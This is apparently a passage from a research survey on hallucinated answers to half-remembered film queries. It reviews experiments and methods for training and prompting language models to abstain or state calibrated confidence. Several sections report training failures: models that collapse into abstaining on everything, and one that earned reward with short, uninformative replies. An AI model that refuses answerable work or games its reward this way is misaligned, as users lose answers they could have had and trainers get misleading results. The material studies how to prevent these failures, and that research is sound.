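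The control experiments rule out the possibility that a cue helps just by disrupting the model's usual opening. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by about 23 percentage points on average. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.

The cue might also just give the answer away, which is harder to rule out. A model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could still guess Paris from a "P". Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their cues, so that a question whose answer is Paris might get the start of "London". They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's own likely candidates, and compared pairs in which the model had given the two starts similar probabilities beforehand. If the cue were only a hint, the model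 should continue either start with equal confidence. The four models tested continued the right start more confidently on 60–67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

That effect is clear but not large. Comparing a model's confidence in a right cue and a wrong one would often show which was right, but the models abandoned their original answer about as often for a wrong cue as for a right one. With a wrong cue, they usually gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another city.

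The models also could not find a good first character on their own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had a program try 36 different first characters and keep the answer the model scored highest. One of the candidates was correct on two thirds of the questions, but this method helped little because the model usually scored its own wrong answer above the correct one. A remedy would need evidence from outside the model, and Sok and colleagues suggest using search.

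Entropy at the first token can also help identify wrong answers. Entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section, is highest there and drops sharply afterwards. First-token entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85 on the English questions, depending on the model and the question set. At the low end of that range, it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the one model examined position by position, it did nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, which supports the earlier point that averaging over a long title can hide doubt about its first word.

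How much of this carries over to titles probably depends on the title, since few old comedies begin with "Another" but thousands begin with "The". In Russian, the first token is often a single letter, and the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested, which is consistent with this. An experiment on film titles would do better to supply the first distinctive word.

Sok and colleagues modelled their cue on experiments in which hearing the first sound of a word helps people out of a tip-of-the-tongue state. Like Calderon and colleagues, they treat the human state only as an analogy. One difference matters for honesty. Brown and McNeill's students felt they knew the word and reported they couldn't produce it, whereas a model that fails to recall something gives a different answer, usually without mentioning any difficulty. These experiments don't measure whether a model has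 anything like the feeling of knowing.

### From a description to a name

Film queries resemble a reverse dictionary, where you look up a word by its meaning. In *Before the Word* (2026), Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) descriptions of 200 everyday objects without their names and examined what happened inside the models.

The first test measured whether the description alone brings the model's internal state close to the state that the name produces. It ranked each object's name against ten control names and scored the reciprocal rank of the correct name, which would average 0.27 by chance. In the best layer, the score reached 0.76 in Qwen, 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.91 in Phi-3. In this sense, information about the name was present before the model wrote anything.

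It is less clear whether the models use that information. Copying all the internal states of a description into a prompt with no description made the right name much more likely, but that is close to copying the description itself, so a large effect is not surprising. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied only the state at the last word of the prompt, taken halfway through the layers, the right name became about 6–16% more likely than with the state from an unrelated description, and no more likely than with the state from a similar object's description. Larger effects appeared only in later layers. Another method, which has the model put its own internal state into words, performed near chance.

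The second question was what happens when a model fails to name an object. SmolLM2 named 148 objects and Phi-3 named 138. They failed to name another 33 and 39, respectively, but chose the right description from four options when shown the name. If only the last step of naming had failed for these objects, a description and its paraphrase should lead to internal states as similar as those for the objects the model named.

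In Phi-3, the objects the model failed to name did about as well as comparable ones it named. In SmolLM2 they did worse (0.78 against 0.93), but that difference didn't hold up in every robustness check. Qwen named only 30 objects, too few for a conclusion. In a further comparison, information about the name was weaker but still present for the unnamed objects in all three models. Failure to name an object may therefore be a matter of degree, where the model has some information about the name but a competing name is stronger.

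This is closer to a half-remembered query than a quiz question is, but AI agents wrote the descriptions, which were accurate and contained no misremembered details or hedges such as "I think". The models are also tiny by current standards, and the study of Wikipedia facts suggests that small models more often lack the knowledge altogether.

### The decision to answer

None of this explains why a model that can't produce the right title offers another one instead of abstaining. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that determines whether one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers or abstains. By their account, the model declines by default because a set of internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) favours "can't answer" whenever a user asks a question. If the question names something familiar, "known entity" features suppress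 this default and the model answers.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a real paper on image recognition that he didn't write. That paper is famous, as are many of the references that models supply for hidden citations.

A half-remembered query doesn't name its target, so it is unclear what would trip such a switch. A familiar name in the description might do it. The person with the Facebook clip mentioned Charlie Chaplin, and a model trained on a lot of text about Chaplin might treat the whole question as one it can answer. If so, adding a famous actor's name to a description too vague to identify the target should make models abstain less often, which would be simple to test.

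Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a more general account that doesn't depend on names. Just before a model wrote its first token, they took its highest score for any token that would begin an abstention and subtracted it from its highest score for any other token. This difference, the commit-abstain margin, is positive if the model leans towards answering. About 98% of the time, its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

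They tested ten models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer and questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. The margin separated the two kinds fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' internal states did carry information about whether a question was answerable. But the margin was positive for 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

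They looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component in each layer of these models. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on the rest, then applied pressure to open or close them all. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open promote abstaining. Together these made up 2% to 12% of each model, with a median of about 5%. The components that promote answering were usually in earlier layers. By the time those that promote abstaining took effect, the model already favoured answering, and their effect was often too weak to reverse this.

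Nguyen and colleagues then strengthened each group up to threefold and measured two error rates.

| Intervention | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Strengthen the components for answering | 42% | 21% |
| Strengthen the components for abstaining | 20% | 42% |

Neither change makes the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Each reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much as changing the break-even confidence would. At far greater strengths, boosting the components for answering could almost eliminate wrongful abstentions, but even with a thousandfold boost to the components for abstaining, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

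Another intervention by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that their labels are a little too simple. Removing the components "for answering" turned 32% of decisions to abstain into answers and only 3% of decisions to answer into abstentions, although the label implies that a model should abstain more without them. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. If so, the picture of an accelerator and a weak brake is only approximate.

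Their most useful result is that the components contain information the models could have used to abstain more selectively. A small classifier that read the components' activity decided correctly 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points better than the model's own margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, and say that their study doesn't address wrong answers to answerable ones. It therefore applies most directly to a searcher who has blended two films or describes one that doesn't exist. When the film is real and the model has failed to recall it, the question is answerable in principle, and there may be no comparable signal to ignore.

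### Which failure calls for which reply

Two failures together produce a confident wrong title. The model doesn't know the right title or can't recall it, and it then answers when it should have abstained or expressed doubt. Only the second failure is a matter of honesty, but the honest reply still depends on whether the model lacks the knowledge or can't recall it.

| Failure | State of the model | Honest reply |
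|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | It has stored nothing that links these details to the film | "I cannot identify this film" |
| Failed recall | It has stored the link but doesn't produce the title | An abstention that leaves open whether it knows the film, or a guess labelled as one |
| Failed abstention | It carries signs of doubt that its reply leaves out | The same answer with the doubt stated, or no title if the doubt is strong |

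A model probably can't reliably tell the first two cases apart, because in both it produces something other than the right title more easily. The safest abstention is therefore "I can't place it, though I might recognise the title", at least for a large model, which recognises much more than it recalls.

A tester who knows the correct title can more easily find the cause of a wrong answer. If the model is given the title *Another Fine Mess* and can't recount the costume and the bicycle, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it can recount them and pick the film out of a list of four, but doesn't name it from the description, it has a recall failure. The tester can then check for failed abstention by asking how likely the title it did name is to be right. If the model gives 15% for a title it has just stated without qualification, it could have expressed that doubt in its answer but didn't.

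## Training a model to admit that it cannot identify the item

Developers can try to train a model to express doubts it would otherwise leave out. They either fine-tune it on examples where the correct reply is "I don't know", or let it answer freely and reward abstaining more than making a mistake. The experiments below use trivia, medical exam questions, logic puzzles and mathematics, not half-remembered queries.

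### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

R-Tuning, from 2024, is one of the early methods. Developers ask a model questions with known answers, change the answer to "I don't know" wherever the model is wrong, and fine-tune it on the result. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They drew 256 answers to each training question and relabelled it only if every answer was wrong. Under that rule, a model that correctly named *Another Fine Mess* once in 256 attempts would still be trained to give that title, even though it would nearly always name another film.

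The method reduces wrong answers but also eliminates many right ones. In closed-book tests on four sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53% to 34% on average, and its right answers fell from 32% to 20%. For Qwen2.5 7B, right answers fell from 23% to 10%.

The labels also go out of date because they apply only to the version of the model that the developers tested, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. If the model later learns to identify the title from the costume and the bicycle, the old label still trains it to abstain. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels of this kind to their reinforcement learning method, the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they blame on this problem.

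Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, found a larger drop in accuracy when they ran R-Tuning before reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on the questions the models answered fell from 69% to 60% for one model and from 65% to 62% for another. Both models had retrieved passages to read, so this wasn't a test of memory.

The model may also learn to write "I don't know" out of habit, without judging whether it knows. After R-Tuning on general-knowledge questions, Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training. Fine-tuning on the same questions without any relabelling cut the success rate to 16%, so the training evidently damaged the model's mathematics, and some of the abstention may have been justified.

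Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a more direct comparison with Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model. For one version of the model, they relabelled the questions it got wrong, and for another, a random 30% of questions. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning. The randomly relabelled version did better on competition mathematics, with 35% right and 26% wrong, against 21% right and 34% wrong for the other, even though random labels contain no information about what the model knows. They suggest that relabelling the mistakes had made the model abstain so often, in about 60% of replies, that the later training could not undo it.

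They also say the random version did better on medical multiple-choice questions, but their figures don't clearly support this. It got 39% right and 40% wrong, while the version with relabelled mistakes got 47% right and 45% wrong. Since the test had only about 100 questions, neither version has a meaningful lead.

### Comparing replies within a group

Reinforcement learning scores what the model currently writes instead of relying on fixed labels. Many recent studies use group relative policy optimization, which repeats four steps for each query.

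1. The model writes several replies, say eight.
2. A grader scores each reply.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
4. The program adjusts the model so that replies above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

The next table shows the result of the subtraction for several groups of eight. A positive number means the training makes such replies more likely.

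| Replies in the group | Scoring | Right title | Wrong title | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1 right, 0 abstention, −1 wrong | – | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1, 0, −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1, 0, −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 wrong | +1, 0, −1 | – | 0 | – |

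If a model answers the same query eight times, giving six wrong titles and two abstentions, right-or-wrong scoring gives all eight answers 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. If right titles instead score 1, abstentions 0 and wrong titles −1, the group's average is −0.75 and the abstentions score above it. Training against the average therefore encourages abstention whenever wrong titles outnumber right ones, which matches the break-even confidence of 50% for a penalty of 1. If the model gets better at a query during training and most of its answers become right, the same scoring discourages abstention.

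A group in which wrong answers outnumber right ones does not penalise abstention, as the third row shows, although Wei and colleagues say that any group with at least one right answer does.

The last row shows a serious weakness of this training, which can't reinforce abstention in a model that never abstains. Terven and colleagues point out that a harsher penalty doesn't help. Their scale gives a right answer 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, so raising *t* lowers every answer's score by the same amount, and subtracting the average score cancels the change.

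Jha and colleagues ran into this problem on competition mathematics. Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training and on none after reinforcement learning alone. When it was fine-tuned on random "I don't know" labels before reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues present this as a success because the model gave about half as many wrong answers as the original. But reinforcement learning alone produced 66% right and 34% wrong answers, compared with 35% right and 26% wrong when fine-tuning came first. By those figures, the model that abstains is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly four times the credit for a right one.

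### TruthRL and Binary RAR

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL uses the +1, 0 and −1 scoring. Its best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which Llama 3.1 8B could read retrieved documents. The closed-book results better reflect what happens when someone asks a chatbot that doesn't search. The table gives averages over the four question sets, and the hallucination rates can be calculated from the other columns.

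| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32% | 53% | 15% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong score | 37% | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% | 30% |

TruthRL gave about six fewer right answers per 100 questions than the version with right-or-wrong scoring, and about 43 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good, so most searchers would readily choose it.

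TruthRL also seems to teach more than a habit of refusing. After training on general-knowledge questions, the R-Tuning model abstained on nearly every mathematics problem, while the TruthRL model, trained on the same questions, abstained on 3% and solved 85%. But these models are already familiar with mathematics, so the result mainly shows that TruthRL training didn't damage an existing skill. It doesn't show that the model would abstain at the right times on an unfamiliar task.

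Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), the method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler score. A reply scores 1 if a second model finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores the same as a right answer, and a model could get full marks by always abstaining. The KL penalty, a common addition to such training, prevents this because it penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The model can then get the reward with the least drift by keeping its right answers and replacing only the wrong ones.

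Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on real chat requests, then tested it on PopQA's factual questions. The model abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

They also checked for over-abstention by asking the questions again with an instruction to guess. The trained model then got 20.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 20.2%, so it had not lost the knowledge. The gap between 20.6% and 18% suggests that only about one abstention in 20 replaced a right answer. General ability did not drop either, with an average score of 62.2 across ten tests, including this one, compared with 61.6 before training. But when the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative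 replies.

Binary RAR's reward would need to change for half-remembered queries. If a searcher is thinking of *Another Fine Mess* and the model answers *Duck Soup*, web pages about either film may not contradict the answer, because no page records which film the searcher saw. The grader would need to be given the confirmed target.

### How large to make the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces reinforced hesitation, which uses the same three outcomes but varies the penalty for a wrong answer. The team trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie. With no penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

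With a penalty of 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but that had fallen to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Developers who stopped the first run around step 80 would have concluded that it had failed in the same way.

The loss of right answers is easier to see on competition mathematics, where the team trained a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by about one per 100 problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but right answers fell from 87.6% to about 63%, a loss of roughly seven right answers for each wrong one prevented.

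Jha and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, so the break-even confidence was (1 + *r*) / 2. The next table shows their results on the medical questions, each of which has four options besides "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
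| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model abstained at a reward of −0.5, and neither had reason to, because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Granite's abstention at higher rewards is harder to justify. It had been right on almost half the questions, so it probably had a good chance on some of them, but it stopped answering those too.

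*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically. If a model starts with a negative average score, it can raise the score to zero by abstaining on everything. Once nearly all its replies are abstentions, the replies in a group earn the same score, so comparing them no longer pushes the model to answer. The KL penalty also pulls the model back towards its original behaviour less and less. A model that starts by naming mostly wrong titles for half-remembered queries could collapse in the same way.

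Changing the size of the reward is also an unreliable way to control how often a model abstains. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Granite would have gone from never abstaining to always abstaining over the same range of rewards.

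Developers might prefer a single model that adjusts when a user states how serious a mistake would be. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one with randomly varied penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only eight points over the range of penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method with a stated confidence threshold in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their model barely responded to the threshold and abstained too often even when the prompt set the penalty at zero.

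Asking again can recover some of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first reply that wasn't an abstention. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%, so the model could solve many of the puzzles it had first abstained on. Retrying might help less with a film query, because it may just produce another guess at the title instead of the better line of reasoning it can find for a puzzle.

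### Rewarding an accurate percentage

A model can also learn to give a title with a percentage, so that the searcher or the application can decide whether it is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states, the reward is

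*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score. Suppose the title's true chance of being right is *p*. The reward is then 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the average is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability, which gives an expected reward of *p*². For a title with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20.

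Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by naming the title it considers most likely. The Brier score alone doesn't encourage this, because a model can get a perfect score by naming absurd titles with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, such a reply earns a reward of 0, and a title with a real chance of being correct earns more on average.

Some other ways of scoring confidence would still teach the model to name absurd titles instead of plausible ones. Damani and colleagues show that the error term must have a limit to prevent this, and the logarithmic score has none. If that score replaced the squared error, a title with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, even if the model stated its confidence as exactly 30%. An absurd title given 0% confidence would earn 0.

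RLCR never rewards abstaining more than guessing, because a calibrated guess with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p*², which can't be negative. It trains a model to label its guesses with a confidence level, so an application that wants abstentions has to hide titles whose confidence is below some cutoff.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward in a different way. They imagined a user with a threshold *t*, who sees the answer only if the stated confidence is at least *t*. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR formula, 2*qc* − *q*², where *q* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on this average, in effect for every possible user at once, worked better than stating one user's threshold in the prompt.

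Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need two paragraphs to answer, often with one or both missing. The next table compares the result with that of ordinary right-or-wrong training. The "other sets" columns average the results on six question sets that the model didn't train on, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Version | Accuracy, trained set | Calibration error, trained set | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
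|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. It still did best on the other datasets, but its stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. If a model trained only on trivia were asked to identify a half-remembered film from a description, its stated confidence could be off by at least as much.

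Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured how much withholding low-confidence answers improved its ratio of right to wrong answers. The gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio became about 2.2 times as high for the small model and 1.2 times for GPT-5. Each figure is relative to the model's own starting point, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the small model was right more often. The mathematics training evidently also helped the small model judge its answers to SimpleQA's factual questions, on which it was about as well calibrated as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it knew far fewer answers.

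CalibraRL combines a confidence penalty with an abstention reward that depends on how the model's other replies to the same question turned out. For the group with six wrong titles and two abstentions, each abstention would earn about +0.49. With five right titles and one wrong, it would earn about −0.44. Averaged over three question sets, Llama 3 8B was right 69% of the time when it answered, compared with 65% under TruthRL. It gained this accuracy by answering fewer questions, and right answers minus wrong ones came to about 22 per 100 questions with both methods. For Qwen2.5 7B, that difference rose from 15.4 with TruthRL to 20.9 with CalibraRL.

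Transfer was uneven here too. After training on TriviaQA, the Llama model scored 9.7 by the same measure on questions people had typed into Google, but −1.4 on questions that combine facts from several documents, which is lower than a model that always abstained would have scored.

### Training the model or training a checker

Developers can instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate checker to judge its answers. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B. They had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, marked all 8,000 answers right or wrong, and trained a small add-on checker to predict the marks. For reinforcement learning, they trained four variants on 504 questions, each with three random seeds.

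The next table shows results on new trivia questions, averaged over break-even confidences of 65% and 85%. The filter is the original model's adjusted P(True) score, its estimate of whether a proposed answer is right.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% |
| Original model with the filter | 20% | 23% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 28% | 22% |
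| Trained checker | 31% | 15% |

The checker answered 50% more questions than the filter and was wrong less often. Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt alone did, but no change to the training recipe produced a consistent gain, and some changes helped with one random seed and hurt with another. A reinforcement learning run took about two hours, compared with under 40 minutes for a checker.

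This comparison of the two approaches isn't fair, because the checker had four times as many questions and a different kind of training. Terven and colleagues say their results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. The checker also transferred poorly to questions typed into Google, where 43% of the answers it showed were wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the approaches more carefully by making each system answer the same share of questions. If two systems both answer 70 of 100 questions and one makes fewer mistakes, that system may have identified more items, or it may have been better at choosing which 30 answers to withhold. The researchers separated these two effects for three models on three closed-book question sets.

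TruthRL was no better at choosing which answers to withhold than a filter based on semantic entropy, the disagreement in meaning among repeated answers. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those on which the filter did. TruthRL had a lower error rate because it gave more right answers.

They then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe of the model's internal activity to decide which answers to show. At equal answer rates, this combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The lead came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with a five-point difference. TruthRL was very slightly ahead on the other two models.

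Even if the separate probe only tied, it would still be the better choice in practice, because its cutoff is easy to change for different searchers. But accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, and the probe kept working because the team refitted it to the trained model. A probe, like the "I don't know" labels, goes out of date when the model changes.

### What training on half-remembered queries would need

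A brief search found no study that trains a model to abstain on half-remembered queries. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divide the literature on such queries into work on psychology, forum data collection, search methods and tests for AI agents, and none of the four is about abstention. The following design is therefore a proposal based on the results above.

Most of the training queries would come from solved threads. Each has a confirmed target, so a grader can score a named title as right or wrong. The group comparison would then reinforce abstention on requests the model usually gets wrong, without anyone having to decide in advance which films the model knows. All threads about one film should go into either training or testing; otherwise the model could pass the test by repeating a title it had just learned. The test threads should also be newer than the model's original training data.

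These threads would also get the model used to long, uncertain descriptions, whereas most of the training questions above are a sentence or two. A model that learned to abstain on trivia might treat length and hedging as signs that it can't answer, and abstain on requests it could solve.

Unsolved threads are harder to use. A reward that treats every title as wrong will punish a model that identifies a film nobody on the forum knew, but if the reward ignores wrong titles, the model learns nothing from these threads. One solution is to score only the titles that somebody can check. A title that belongs to no existing film is wrong whatever the searcher had in mind, and so is a film released after the searcher saw theirs. If the model names a real film that fits well, the developers could ask the original poster whether it is the right one or leave the reply out of training.

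Penalizing invented titles more heavily than wrong real ones can make the wrong real ones more likely, because training compares each answer with its group's average. Suppose a wrong real title scores −1, an invented one −3 and an abstention 0, and a group contains three wrong real titles, three invented ones and two abstentions. The average is −1.5, so training reinforces each wrong real title for scoring 0.5 above it. Abstentions score 1.5 above the average, three times as much, and the effect disappears once the model stops inventing titles. Early in training, however, the model could learn to replace invented titles with those of famous films that are also wrong.

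As suggested earlier, a language model could write descriptions of invented plots, which would provide queries for which every title is wrong. Each description needs to be paired with one that the same model wrote from a real plot using the same prompt. Otherwise, the trained model could learn to abstain whenever a description sounds machine-written, which would earn full reward in training but be useless to a searcher.

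The set should also include real requests with one detail changed and the target left the same. If false details appear only in queries about invented films, the model may learn to abstain whenever something doesn't match. For example, the person who remembered a horse in *Another Fine Mess* should still get the title.

The share of unanswerable queries in the training data affects a model's calibration as well as its caution. Suppose a model names the right film for 60% of answerable queries and can't tell them from unanswerable ones. If 30% of the training queries are unanswerable, it will learn to state 42% confidence. If only 5% of real queries are unanswerable, it will be right 57% of the time, so its confidence will be too low. Nobody knows the real share for chatbots, so developers would have to estimate it from actual use and then adjust the model's stated confidence.

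Large models have often stored a link that they can't immediately recall. If the training scores only quick replies, it will reinforce abstention on films that the model could have named after some reasoning. Letting the model reason before each scored reply would reduce this risk, but it would make training slower and more expensive.

To measure over-abstention, testers could follow Chen and colleagues and repeat each query the model declined to answer, this time telling it to guess. They should also keep some kinds of item out of training, such as by training on films and books and testing on games and songs. The uneven transfer between sets of ordinary questions suggests that a model could learn to abstain sensibly on films but still guess freely, or refuse too often, when someone partly describes a song.

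## Prompts, search, questions back and lists of candidates

Most people who use or build on a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change the prompt, hide answers that seem doubtful, let the model search or ask clarifying questions, or have it offer several titles instead of one. The experiments below on prompts and hiding doubtful answers use ordinary factual questions, while those on search, clarifying questions and lists use half-remembered queries.

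### Prompts that put a price on mistakes

The simplest approach is to tell the model to reply "I don't know" when it is unsure. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a longer prompt with three parts: a request for a confidence figure with each answer, a scoring scheme, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, so the break-even confidence is 70%. The scores appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

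Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked again and required a best guess, which shows how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, calculated from the reported answer and error rates.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure | 23% | 6% | 71% |
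| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Stated confidence, with the least certain answers hidden | 38% | 18% | 44% |

About a fifth of I-CALM's abstentions replaced a right answer. Zong and colleagues consider the simple instruction too cautious, but whether it is depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, it scores the same as I-CALM, about 16 points per 100 questions, and with a penalty of 3 it scores much better. I-CALM suits queries about a half-remembered film, where a wrong title usually does little harm. The simple instruction is also unpredictable. It led Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

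I-CALM's main result is a 28.7% average improvement over hiding the answers with the lowest stated confidence, measured by how well abstentions pick out wrong answers. By the reported figures, this averages gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for a small Gemini model with an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

Each part of the prompt has some effect. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and more of its answers were wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered 25%.

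But the model doesn't seem to calculate its expected score. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lifted the break-even confidence above 99%, yet the share of the model's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still gave about two thirds of the right answers it had. The payoffs appear to make the model more cautious in general without setting a particular threshold.

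### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In November 2026, Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models from four related families. The prompt included Kalai and colleagues' rule that the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below a given threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of abstentions.

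| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect on abstention, but the threshold had almost none. Abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. At 93%, abstention had little room to increase, but in four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions with the line, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points.

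On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

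Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%, and a request for a brief reply led to 9%. A searcher who writes "just give me the title" may therefore discourage abstention, though nobody has tested this on half-remembered queries.

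These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the additional tests had 32 billion. The stronger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough. A high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model is following the rule.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

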